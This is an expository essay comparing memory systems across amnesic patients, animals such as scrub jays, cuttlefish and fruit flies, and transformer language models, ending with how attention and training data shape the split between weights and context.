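Researchers disagree about whether his language was normal. He understood complex sentences and jokes with double meanings, but *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* argues that he had language problems even though his IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72. Others attribute any mild problems to his limited education or to brain damage outside the hippocampal region. Either way, a normal IQ does not guarantee that all intellectual abilities are intact.

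### K.C. and the learning of facts

After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Tulving's patient K.C. could neither recall events from his life nor imagine his future. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he had widespread brain damage, including the loss of nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides. His general intelligence, language and working memory were intact, and he kept most of the general knowledge he had learned before the accident. For example, he knew that his family owned a summer cottage but could not remember a single visit.

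K.C.'s injuries were too widespread to show exactly which part of the brain episodic memory depends on. His case does show that a person can reason and use general knowledge without being able to recall any event. But he had 30 years of normal memory in which to acquire that knowledge, and H.M. had 27.

Developmental amnesia, which follows damage to the hippocampus early in life, provides a better test of whether people need episodic memory to acquire knowledge. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three cases in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*. They reported that one patient was injured at birth, one by age four and one at age nine, although later accounts put the second injury at birth too. All three had severe amnesia for everyday events, but they went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual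 knowledge were in the low average to average range.

Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) welcomed the idea that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not to learn facts. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola objected the same year that the patients might have enough episodic memory left to help them learn facts. According to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a review that defends a role for the hippocampus in general knowledge, the patients' hippocampi were 43 to 61 percent of normal size, which may mean that almost all the neurons in them had gone. But later scans of one patient, Jon, showed activity in what remained of his hippocampus during memory tasks.

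Repetition complicates the comparison further, because a child encounters the same fact many times but goes to a particular birthday party only once. Suppose a damaged memory system has a 10 percent chance of retaining something from one exposure, and a healthy one has a 60 percent chance. If exposures have independent effects, the damaged system will retain 10 percent of single events but 96 percent of facts presented 30 times (1 − 0.9^30), while the healthy system will retain nearly all of those facts. A single weakened system could therefore produce severe amnesia for events and nearly normal general knowledge. To rule this out, researchers need to give patients the same number of exposures to facts and to events.

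Age at injury may also matter, since a young brain might reorganise itself. In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared six children injured before their first birthday with five injured between the ages of 6 and 14. *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, a study of new learning after childhood amnesia, explains that damage in middle childhood or even early adolescence can produce the same pattern as damage in infancy. The older children, however, had years of normal learning before they were injured.

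### Adults who cannot relive their past

Some healthy people have had severely deficient autobiographical memory all their lives. In 2015, Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three middle-aged adults who knew facts about their past but could not relive it. The University of Toronto's *Living in the third person* compares this to having experienced the past in the third person. The three adults did poorly on tests of episodic memory, especially for visual material, but learned normally when a task did not require recalling a particular experience. They lived normal, independent lives.

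In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the researchers warned that they had made many statistical comparisons. They found no sign of classic developmental amnesia in the participants' histories or brain scans. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers left open whether such people are at the low end of normal variation or have a distinct condition.

Salim, Dickson and Collings (2026) describe a similar case in *Fragments of Self*. A 60-year-old military veteran had always had trouble recalling events from his life, and knew about his past mainly from family and friends. A brain scan revealed what was probably an air-gun pellet beneath his right eye socket, but he could not remember how it got there. He scored 95 out of 100 on a cognitive test used to screen for dementia, and had no difficulty with everyday life.

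These cases are strong evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a sense of reliving the past. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it requires any memory of single events, because someone who cannot relive last week's meeting may still know that it took place and what people decided, which H.M. usually would not.

### The reverse case in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease affects the basal ganglia, which help people learn habits. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire gave the weather prediction task to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease who did not have dementia. On each trial of this task, participants see one, two or three of four cards and predict rain or sunshine. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for* reports that one card usually goes with rain 75 percent of the time in this task, another goes with sunshine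 75 percent of the time, and the other two are each correct 57 percent of the time. Because every card is sometimes misleading, remembering one trial helps little, and participants have to learn what usually happens.

The patients with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning to predict the weather but remembered the training session normally. The amnesic patients had trouble remembering the training session but learned to predict the weather normally. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that they showed no deficit for at least the first 50 trials, which leaves open whether they would have kept up with healthy people during longer training.

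Parkinson's disease may affect more than habits. *Advanced Parkinson's disease effect on goal-directed and habitual processes* compared 16 patients with 20 healthy people as they learned which joystick movement went with each of three patterns. The patients were slower to find the correct movement and slower to repeat it reliably. Only the second problem persisted in a later session and was worse in people with more advanced disease, which supports a link between the disease and habit learning.

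These patients had also lost much less than an agent built on the Common Model would lose without its procedural memory, because they could still make a prediction and explain it. The 1996 study therefore shows that people can learn habits poorly and still remember facts and events well, but not that a mind could do without procedural memory in the broader sense used in cognitive architectures.

### The logic of double dissociation

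In a dissociation, a patient has lost one ability and kept another, but this can happen even if both abilities depend on the same system. Suppose that remembering events requires 80 percent of a memory system's capacity and learning habits requires 40 percent. Damage that leaves 60 percent will impair memory for events and spare habit learning. No amount of damage to this system could impair habit learning and leave memory for events intact. A double dissociation, in which different patients show opposite patterns, therefore rules out the explanation that one task needs more of a single shared resource.

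Losing one kind of memory while keeping another doesn't establish that there are two memory systems, because both kinds could draw on the same stored information. A library, for example, might have an author index and a subject index for the same books. Losing either index would make it hard to find books that way, but people could still use the other.

Milner and colleagues described a patient, K.M., who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes. He made only one mistake when picking out 12 recently seen faces from a set of 25, but on the card-sorting test he kept using rules that no longer worked. H.M. and two other amnesic patients did well at sorting and badly at recognising faces. Each task draws on many processes, and the two injuries damaged different ones. This double dissociation therefore doesn't show that the brain has one system for sorting cards and another for recognising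 faces.

In 1995 David Plaut showed that damage to different parts of one artificial reading network could cause more errors on abstract words in some cases and on concrete words in others, even though the network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word.

*Asking the right questions* adds that the usual inference assumes memory processes don't normally interact. If amnesic patients can do a task that people with damaged basal ganglia cannot, the procedural system may be enough for that task, but healthy people might still use declarative memory for it too. Patients can also compensate. Teena Moody and colleagues reported in 2004 that people with Parkinson's disease showed activity in the medial temporal lobe during the weather prediction task, which suggests that declarative memory was partly making up for their weaker habit learning.

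Sherry and Schacter's definition of separate systems also requires evidence that the two abilities follow different rules of operation. Amnesic patients provide some of this evidence. When they learn facts through long training, they can often use those facts only in much the same form in which they learned them, whereas healthy people apply facts flexibly. This suggests that the patients learn in a different way, not just more slowly.

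### Acquiring intelligence, using it and living independently

H.M. and K.C. are good evidence that people can *use* intelligence without normal episodic memory, at least for short tasks. Most questions on an intelligence test take seconds or minutes to answer and require only working memory and old knowledge, both of which these men had kept. But in a long project, each day's work depends on the work before it. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a patient who was a PhD student when an illness damaged his hippocampus on both sides. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language and reasoning were normal, but he had to give up his degree because of his memory.

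The evidence about *acquiring* intelligence comes mainly from developmental amnesia. It suggests that a child can learn language and a normal range of facts with very poor memory for events. But these children still have working memory, can learn skills, and recognise things much better than they recall them. H.M. learned very few of the words that entered English after his operation. He had lost more tissue around the hippocampus than the children had, and nobody knows how much he would have learned with the same injury at birth.

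Losing general knowledge damages intelligence more than losing memory for events does. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys parts of the temporal lobes, gradually forget what words mean and what objects are for, but early on they often recall recent events fairly well. Losing working memory altogether would probably make reasoning impossible. In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only one or two spoken digits but had normal long-term learning. He had lost mainly short-term memory for speech, not working memory as a whole.

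Living independently depends much more on memory for recent events. H.M.'s mother looked after him for years and had to tell him where to find the lawnmower, even when he had used it the day before. In his forties he had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but after six months he could not describe the work. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that children and adolescents with developmental amnesia also depend heavily on relatives and teachers.

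Some people with amnesia do better than others. Jon, who has a verbal IQ of 108, worked as a gardener's assistant. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* describes H.C., a woman with developmental amnesia. She finished mainstream high school and a year of technical college, then left a culinary course after a year. She had a normal number of close relationships and was engaged at 23.

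The adults with severely deficient autobiographical memory managed without this kind of help, so independence evidently does not require a sense of reliving the past. People do need up-to-date information about what has happened and what to do next, but those who cannot retain it may be able to get it from a notebook or another person.

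## Whether distantly related animals have the same kinds of memory

Studies of amnesia show what people can do after losing part of the brain, but every patient started with a human brain. Comparing humans with distantly related animals can show whether minds with a different ancestry develop the same abilities and divide memory in the same way.

The value of such a comparison depends on how each species got the feature. Rats, monkeys and people all use the hippocampus to remember particular events. They inherited it from a common ancestor, which makes it *homologous*. However many species share a homologous feature, evolution produced it only once, so it may be an accident of history, like the blind spot in the vertebrate eye. *Convergence*, in which separate lineages develop a similar feature independently, is better evidence that the feature solves a problem with few other solutions.

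Even convergent evolution is evidence only that animals need a trait for a particular way of life. Powered flight evolved four times (in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats), each time with wings, which suggests that animals need wings to fly, but not that all animals need wings. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many lineages faced the same problem and solved it differently. If three out of three lineages developed memory for single events, that memory may be essential for their way of life, but three out of thirty would suggest that there are good alternatives.

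### Scrub jays

Scrub jays, members of the crow family, hide food and return for it later. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, tested whether the jays remember what they hid, where and how long ago. The birds preferred wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but unlike peanuts, the worms rot.

Each bird received a sand-filled ice-cube tray surrounded by a distinctive arrangement of Lego bricks. A clear cover blocked half the tray, and the bird had 15 minutes to bury one of the foods in the open half. It buried the other food in the other half 120 hours later. After another four hours, it could search the whole tray. The worms had therefore been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the bird had buried first. Every trial used a new tray, so a bird could not gradually learn that one place was good.

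Before the tests, three groups of birds had different experiences of what happened to old worms. In the tests, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not see or smell what they had buried.

| Group | State of 124-hour-old worms during training | First search when worms were 4 hours old | First search when worms were 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Rotten | 80% worm side | 100% peanut side |
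| Replenish | Replaced with fresh worms | 100% worm side | 100% worm side |
| Pilfer | Missing | 100% worm side | 71% worm side, 29% peanut side |

The Replenish group shows that the birds did not simply forget worms faster than peanuts. The person who recorded the searches also didn't know what had happened during caching. The long interval was five days plus four hours. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, explains that this controlled for daily rhythms. But the numbers were small. Six of the 23 birds failed to store both foods and dropped out of the analysis, and the 80 percent in the table is four birds out of five.

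Birds in the Degrade group could also have learned a simpler strategy, searching wherever they had last buried something. This would have worked because whenever worms were the better choice, the worm side was the one the bird had used most recently. According to *Time in mind*, follow-up experiments ruled out the relative familiarity of the trays as an explanation.

*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) also reports that jays could distinguish caches of the same food in the same place that differed only in when the birds had made them. The jays could also use information learned after hiding the food, such as how quickly it spoils, to change where they searched. These results suggest that the birds store the details of a caching event together and can use them in new ways. Researchers have run what-where-when tests on many other species, but few of those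 studies have checked for either feature.

### Cuttlefish and octopuses

Cuttlefish are molluscs, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. They have no hippocampus. They live for about two years, spend most of that time hiding from predators, and have to find food quickly when they come out.

Jozet-Alves, Bertin and Clayton (2013), in *Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish*, adapted the jay experiment to the cuttlefish's way of life. National Geographic's *Cuttlefish Remember What, Where and When They Ate* reports that they tested three cuttlefish, which liked crab but much preferred shrimp. Two identical markers showed where each food would appear, and their positions changed every day. After a first meal, crab was available again within an hour, but shrimp only after three hours. The cuttlefish almost always went to the crab marker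 after one hour and to the shrimp marker after three.

In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (2021), Schnell, Clayton and colleagues gave a similar test to six cuttlefish aged 10 months and six aged 22 months, which is close to the end of a cuttlefish's life. Live shrimp became available again after three hours, and prawn meat after one. The researchers put food in the water only after the animal had chosen, so the animal could not choose by smell. Both age groups succeeded, with similar proportions of correct choices. The older animals reached the target of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials sooner than the younger ones.

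Another 12 cuttlefish learned a fixed timetable, with food in one place at 9 a.m., another at noon and a third at 3 p.m. Schnell and colleagues called this a test of semantic-like memory because the same rule held every day. When the researchers skipped the earlier feeds, most of the animals still went to the right place for the time of day, so they had not just memorised the order of the places. Performance on this task didn't decline with age either.

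In people, episodic memory usually declines earlier than semantic memory, which is one reason to think they are separate. Neither kind declined in cuttlefish, so the study provides no such evidence. It shows that cuttlefish can use both a lasting rule and the details of one meal, but not whether they use separate systems to do so. Schnell and colleagues also caution that the groups were small and the two tasks may not have been equally difficult.

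Cuttlefish can also remember whether they detected something by sight or smell. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) trained them to choose one panel after seeing a crab and another after smelling one. All of them chose correctly after an hour's delay, and most did after three hours. Scimex's *Cuttlefish can form false memories too* describes later research suggesting that they may form false memories by combining features of an event incorrectly. If so, they may reconstruct events from separate details, as people do.

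Octopuses did much worse on a version of the cuttlefish task in *Unruly octopuses are the rule* (2022), by Poncet, Desnous and colleagues. Only one of the seven common octopuses, Teddy, learned when each food would return, and she needed 43 trials, compared with about 21 for the cuttlefish in the 2013 study. She then passed the test with changing locations by choosing correctly in 10 out of 12 consecutive trials. Guessing would produce a score that good in about 2 percent of sets of 12, but Teddy's 21 trials contained ten overlapping sets, so luck is a little more plausible than that figure suggests. The other octopuses used simpler strategies, such as returning to the pot that had last provided food.

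Poncet and colleagues suggest that octopuses have less need to keep track of time than cuttlefish do. Octopuses can defend themselves or build a shelter, and much of their prey, such as mussels, stays in one place and takes a long time to replenish. That would explain why octopuses rarely show the same ability as cuttlefish, even though the two are closely related and have similar brains. It also means a large cephalopod brain doesn't automatically produce memory for single events, or at least doesn't lead the animal to use it.

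### What else could explain the results

Tulving believed that mammals and birds have rich general knowledge but that only humans have episodic memory. The psychologist Michael Corballis once agreed. He explains in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* that he changed his mind partly because of experiments on apes, rats, jays and cuttlefish. Others think the animals could have succeeded in these experiments without remembering any event.

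One explanation is that memories fade, and a jay learns to look for worms when its memory of hiding them is strong and to avoid them when it is weak, without needing a record of the date. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) discusses a computer model by Johanni Brea and colleagues that combines learned associations with a mechanism that tracks a memory's age, and can account for the caching behaviour of jays. But such a bird would still need to know what it had hidden in a particular place on one occasion. The model explains how a jay might keep track of "when", and may describe how episodic-like memory works rather than show that jays lack it.

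A second possibility is that animals learn rules about time. In one experiment, rats found chocolate in one arm of a maze, where it reappeared only if the test took place in the morning. They returned to that arm more often in the morning. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, counts this as evidence of what-where-when memory, but a rat could succeed by noticing the time of day and remembering where it had just eaten. This explanation works less well for the jays, because they could not use the time of day to tell how old the worms were.

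Kandimalla, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior*, reproduced the choices of the cuttlefish with a simple table. Each cell holds the expected value of one food at one hour in one place, and changes after each visit by the rule

change = 0.1 × (reward − current value)

A shrimp is worth 4 points, but one shrimp raises an empty cell in the table to only 0.4, because each cell holds a running average. A running average cannot preserve a record of a single day. The simulated cuttlefish succeeded because shrimp always appeared in the same corner at the same hour. The real cuttlefish faced new locations every day, and the table updates too slowly for that. The simulation shows that a running average is enough to learn a timetable, but it leaves out the part of the experiment that required memory of a single meal.

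The hardest alternative to rule out is knowledge without recollection. Zentall suggests that a jay might know that there are worms on the left, and update this to "rotten worms" as time passes, without remembering hiding them.

Zentall prefers to test for recollection by asking an animal an *unexpected question* about something it had no reason to memorise. He and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green one if they had not. They then presented the two lights unexpectedly during a different task. The pigeons answered correctly about 66 percent of the time, and more than 80 percent of the time when the presence or absence of food had been a surprise. However, the question came immediately after the event, so the pigeons might have relied on short-term memory. Dolphins have also recalled details that nobody had trained them to notice, including which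 person had been present.

Boyle and Brown doubt that semantic memory is a simpler explanation, because it isn't clear what semantic memory in a jay would be. *Kinds of Semantic Memory Across Kinds of Mind*, a 2026 conference abstract, distinguishes seven things researchers mean by the term, including generalising over many experiences, abstraction, storing the meanings of words, and a conscious feeling of knowing. A cuttlefish that learns a feeding timetable generalises over many days, but it needn't have anything like a person's knowledge of words. Saying that an animal "merely has semantic memory" is incomplete without specifying which of these it has.

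Whether animals consciously relive past events is a separate disagreement. Boyle and Brown argue that researchers could gather evidence about parts of the experience, such as whether an animal represents the order of events, even if no single experiment could prove that the animal relives them. They also warn against treating every difference from humans as proof of a different kind of memory. Hearts also differ between species, with two chambers in fish and four in humans, but they are still the same kind of organ.

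Even with these questions unsettled, the best experiments support the claim that some animals use information from a single occasion. Even if a jay only keeps a record of what it hid, where and how long ago, that record contains much of what an observer would want to know about the event. It is uncertain how widespread the ability is. A 2010 study found what-where-when memory in great apes, but a 2020 study found no evidence of it. People sometimes fail these tests too, as Davies and Clayton note, and those who do well on one version do not necessarily do well on another. The tests may therefore measure several abilities, and failing one is weak evidence that an animal lacks memory for events.

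### Brains with and without a hippocampus

All vertebrates inherited a counterpart of the human hippocampus from an ancestor that lived about 500 million years ago. Boyle and Brown consider this only weak evidence that all vertebrates have episodic memory, because the structure also serves navigation and its role may have changed as the primate brain evolved.

Rodents with damage to the hippocampus do worse on both what-where-when tests and unexpected questions. Some cells in the hippocampus respond to places and others to the passage of time. *Modelling of What‐Where‐When Everyday Memories in Rats* (Kanakis, Morris and Gobbo, 2025) points out that researchers still don't know how these cells combine to form a single memory, and proposes new tasks to study this.

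Birds need the hippocampus to find their caches. Selmaan Chettih and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity in chickadees and found that each act of hiding food produced its own pattern, which they compared to a barcode. The pattern returned shortly before the bird retrieved that food, but not when it merely visited the place. A memory for single events needs distinct codes like these. But because birds and mammals both inherited a hippocampus, jays are weaker evidence of convergence than cuttlefish are. The bird hippocampus also seems to receive less input that already combines several senses, so a bird may store less about each event.

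The vertical lobe is central to learning in cephalopods. In an octopus, it contains about 25 million tiny neurons, which receive signals from far fewer cells and pass them to a much smaller number of output cells. Kandimalla and colleagues compare this broad design with the hippocampus, but stress that the two structures are not homologous and may work differently in detail.

In 2008, Tal Shomrat and colleagues tested the vertical lobe's role by stimulating it in octopuses until its connections could not strengthen much further, then teaching the animals not to attack a red ball. The octopuses learned during the session but remembered the lesson poorly the next day, which suggests that short-term and long-term memory have partly separate mechanisms. Neither cuttlefish study examined the brain during the what-where-when test, so the vertical lobe's role in that task is still a guess.

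| Group | Main structure | Relation to the human hippocampus | Separate circuits for fast and slow memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Hippocampus | Homologous | Yes, the hippocampus and neocortex, although the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly |
| Birds | Hippocampus | Homologous, but with different inputs | Song and cache memory use different circuits, but it is unclear whether cache memories later move elsewhere |
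| Cephalopods | Vertical lobe | Evolved independently | Partly, on the evidence from octopuses |
| Insects | Mushroom bodies | Evolved independently, possibly from a shared precursor | Yes, at least for smells in fruit flies |

### Memory in fruit flies

Researchers understand the circuits of insect memory best in the fruit fly. In the standard experiment, flies smell one odour while receiving electric shocks, then another odour without shocks. Later they choose between two tubes, one for each odour, and most avoid the odour that came with shocks.

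The timing of practice affects how long fruit flies remember what they learn. In 1994, Tim Tully and colleagues reported that ten training sessions with rests between them produced a memory that lasted at least a week and required the flies to make new proteins. Ten sessions without rests produced a memory that faded within about four days and did not require new proteins.

Smells reach a pair of structures called the mushroom bodies, each of which contains about 2,000 neurons known as Kenyon cells. A given smell strongly activates only about 5 percent of them, or 100 cells. If two smells activated random sets of 100 cells, the sets would share

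100 × 100 / 2,000 = 5 cells

on average, so learning about one smell would change only 5 percent of the connections that the other uses. If each smell activated half of the cells, this overlap would be 50 percent. Andrew Lin and colleagues confirmed in 2014 that the fly depends on this arrangement. When they blocked the inhibition that keeps most Kenyon cells quiet, flies could still tell very different smells apart but confused similar ones. This is pattern separation, which complementary learning systems theory attributes to the hippocampus.

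The Kenyon cells connect, in 15 compartments, to output neurons that make the fly more likely to approach or avoid a smell. A shock releases dopamine in certain compartments, which weakens the connections there from whichever Kenyon cells are active. If the output neuron in that compartment normally promotes approach, the smell now attracts the fly less, and the fly turns away.

Yoshinori Aso and Gerald Rubin showed in 2016 that different compartments learn by different rules. They used light to activate chosen dopamine neurons in place of a shock or reward. One compartment formed a memory after a single brief pairing, while another needed repeated pairings but kept the memory for days. Compartments also differed in how easily new learning replaced old. Sherry and Schacter define memory systems by their rules of operation, and by that definition these results are good evidence that a very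 small brain has more than one memory system.

However, in these experiments both the fast and slow compartments store how good or bad a smell is, and neither is known to record a particular occasion on which the fly met it. The fly's systems therefore don't correspond to episodic and semantic memory. The results support the idea that learners benefit from learning at several speeds, but they also show that an animal can have separate fast and slow systems without having separate systems for events and facts.

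Flies also have something that partly resembles replay. Ugur Dag and colleagues found in 2019 that dopamine neurons involved in learning about courtship became active again during later sleep, and that this reactivation helped form a long-term memory. But reactivating a teaching signal is simpler than replaying a sequence of places, as a rat's hippocampus does.

### Learning without neurons

Some organisms learn without any neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls in search of food. In 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing harmless doses of quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that they avoid. The slime moulds crossed slowly at first, but after several days they were almost as fast as those on a plain bridge. Those used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they were not simply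 tired or less sensitive to everything. After two days without the substance, they became cautious again.

Slime moulds show *habituation*, a gradual loss of response to something harmless, which belongs to Squire's nondeclarative category. The mechanism may be very different from a brain's. Aurèle Boussard and colleagues found in 2019 that slime moulds habituated to salt had absorbed some of it, and that both the salt and the habituation persisted through a month of dormancy. The salt itself may have acted as the memory. Vogel and Dussutour had earlier found that a trained slime mould could pass its habituation to an untrained one by fusing with it for a few hours, which brains cannot do.

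A slime mould can store information outside its body. It leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places that already have slime on them. In 2012, Chris Reid and colleagues placed slime moulds in a U-shaped trap with food on the far side. On a clean surface, 96 percent reached the food, but only 33 percent did when the researchers had already covered the surface with slime, which made the trail useless.

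Single cells from animals can also respond to the spacing of repeated signals. Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that human kidney cells in a dish reacted more strongly a day later to four short chemical pulses with breaks between them than to one long pulse. The benefit of spaced practice may therefore come partly from chemistry that cells had before brains evolved. None of these experiments shows memory for a particular event, but they do show that some learning requires much less than four kinds of memory.

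### What has evolved more than once

The best case for convergence comes from circuit design. The insect mushroom bodies and the octopus vertical lobe both spread signals across many small cells, and the mammalian hippocampus does something similar at its input. These circuits suit pattern separation, which should help any learner that stores associations in shared connections.

These circuits may not have evolved entirely independently, though. Raju Tomer and colleagues reported in 2010 that similar combinations of genes are active in the developing mushroom bodies of a marine worm and in the part of the vertebrate brain that becomes the cortex and hippocampus. The common ancestor of worms and vertebrates may have had a simple precursor of both structures. Flies, molluscs and mammals also share many of the molecules that strengthen connections between neurons. An artificial learner would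 inherit none of this, so evidence from animals cannot show that it would need the same circuits.

Mammals, octopuses and flies also have separate mechanisms for brief and lasting memories. This fits the argument that no single learning rate suits every task, although the mechanisms are arranged differently in different species. In mammals, the hippocampus can help train the neocortex, while in flies some short-term and long-term memories form in parallel. In 2009, Josh Dubnau's group found that restoring a learning gene in one set of Kenyon cells repaired short-term memory in mutant flies, but long-term memory required the gene in a different set.

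Evidence that distantly related animals independently evolved the ability to recall single events comes mainly from jays and cuttlefish. Both had to judge whether food was worth looking for, given how long ago they had stored or eaten it. Hummingbirds face a similar problem, because a flower they have emptied takes time to refill. Healy, Hurly and colleagues (2024), in *The function of episodic memory in animals*, regard experiments with artificial flowers as some of the strongest evidence for episodic memory in the wild. Such foragers probably benefit from remembering single visits. However, most of the tests involve food, and Davies and Clayton report that chickadees tested in an unnatural setting failed to remember when something had happened.

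There is much less evidence that distantly related animals have separate episodic and semantic memory systems, as humans do. Cuttlefish can learn both a fixed timetable and where shrimp are on a particular day, but a single system might be enough for both. A stronger test would look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of brain damage impairs memory for that day's location but spares memory for the timetable, and another kind does the reverse.

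## How memory is divided inside language models

Unlike flies, octopuses and people, language models inherited nothing from a common ancestor. Engineers train them to predict text and give them no separate stores for facts, events and skills. If they still developed the same divisions of memory as people, this would suggest that learning itself tends to produce those divisions. The test is imperfect, because engineers designed part of a language model's memory and people wrote the text it learns from.

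### Weights and context

A language model holds information in its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and the context is the text the model is currently processing, including the user's messages and its own replies. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

During training, the model receives text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. A learning rule then changes the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to store grammar, facts and ways of solving problems in shared connections, as in the network that learned about robins and penguins. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so conversations with users don't change them.

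Suppose a user writes, "The captain of the ferry Velmora is Ostrick." Both names are invented, so the model cannot have learned this in training. Some pages later the user asks who the captain is, and the model begins its reply, "The captain of the Velmora is". To predict the next word, it has to retrieve the name from its context, using an operation called *attention*.

At each layer of the network, the weights convert every token into a key and a value, and convert the current token into a query. All three are lists of numbers. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this point, a key represents the kind of information a token can provide, and a value is the information itself. The model compares the query with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives a score *s*. It then turns the scores into shares and combines the values in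 proportion:

share of a token = e^*s* / (sum of e^*s* over all tokens so far)

output = sum of (each token's share × its value)

If "Ostrick" scores 5, "ferry" scores 2, and "captain" and "Velmora" score 1 each, the shares are about 92 percent for "Ostrick", 5 percent for "ferry" and less than 2 percent for each of the other two. The output is mostly the value of "Ostrick", and later layers turn it into a high probability for that name. The name's key can match a query about captains because earlier layers have added information from the surrounding words.

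A real model has many attention units, called heads, in each of its layers, and each head computes its own scores. Between the attention steps, feed-forward layers process each token separately, using only the weights. Software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and AI agents, describes this key-value cache as the main form of working memory in a language model.

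When the user opens a new conversation, the cache is empty and the weights are unchanged. If the user asks about the Velmora, the model may respond that it doesn't know, or it may give a plausible but wrong name. It still has its general knowledge of captains and ferries, but the fact about Ostrick is gone unless someone saved it outside the model or used it for further training.

### Comparison with the human divisions

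Weights and context resemble the slow and fast learners of complementary learning systems theory. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to the neocortex and the context to the hippocampus. James McClelland, who helped devise the theory, co-wrote the paper. The abstract of *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes the same comparison but qualifies it with "in a sense".

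That qualification matters because an ordinary language model has no equivalent of replay or consolidation. Nothing passes from its context to its weights, however often the user mentions Ostrick.

Weights and context count as two memory systems by Sherry and Schacter's definition because they follow different rules. Training stores a fact in the weights through many small changes, and the fact stays there indefinitely, while the context takes in a sentence in one pass and keeps it only until someone clears the context. But the context depends on the weights, which produce the queries and keys, so a model with badly damaged weights could not use its context either.

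The difference between the two stores is also less deep than it looks. Suppose a network stores pairs of keys and values in one grid of connections. For each pair, it multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key and adds the products to the grid. Applying a query to the grid then gives

sum of (match between the query and each key × that key's value)

This is the attention calculation without the step that turns scores into shares. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to relate attention to a model of human recall. The equivalence means that separate records and shared connections can sometimes serve the same function. But the grid has a limited capacity, whereas the cache grows with the text. If each key has 100 entries, the grid can hold at most 100 pairs without interference.

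The split between weights and context does not match the human split between declarative and procedural memory. The weights hold both facts, such as that Paris is in France, and skills, such as translating French. The context can also supply both. A model can improve at a task from examples in its context, which is called *in-context learning*. For instance, a user might teach a model a made-up code with a few coded words and their solutions. If the user then cleared the context, the model would lose both the code and Ostrick's name. H.M., by contrast, lost new facts but kept his new skill at mirror drawing.

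| Human memory | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Context | Can hold a very long text instead of a few items |
| Episodic | Context | Disappears completely when someone clears it |
| Semantic | Weights | The same weights also hold skills |
| Procedural | Weights | The same weights also hold facts |

A language model's context serves as both working memory and a record of events. An amnesic patient can hold a number in mind for a few minutes but forget a recent lunch, which suggests that human brains store the two kinds of information differently. A language model, by contrast, stores the user's latest instruction and a remark from a hundred pages earlier in the same cache, and retrieves both by attention.

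### Training data that favour each kind of learning

The design of transformers lets them draw on their context, but they don't always learn from it. Chan and colleagues investigated which training data lead transformers to learn from context. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 kinds of handwritten character from many alphabets. The transformer received eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then had to give the label of a ninth image.

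Each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could solve many of the problems either by storing the labels in its weights or by finding a matching image in the context and copying its label. The researchers used two tests to see which method the model had learned. The first gave arbitrary labels to characters the model had never seen, so it could find the answer only in the context. The second used familiar characters but left the matching one out of the context, so the model had to rely on its weights.

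The model learned better from its context when the training data were *bursty*, meaning that the same character appeared several times in one sequence. This learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. The model relied more on its context when characters had several possible labels or varied more in appearance. Each of these changes tended to make it worse at using its weights.

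The two abilities coexisted when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues drew characters from a Zipf distribution, in which

frequency of a character ∝ 1 / rank^*α*

With *α* = 0, every character is equally common, and the model learned only from the context. With *α* = 1, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters, including rotated and mirrored versions, make up about 29 percent of the data. The model stored these in its weights and used the context for new characters. At higher values of *α*, it relied increasingly on its weights and lost the ability to learn from the context. It never memorised the rare characters. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with *α* close to 1, which may help explain why language models can both store information in their weights and learn from the context.

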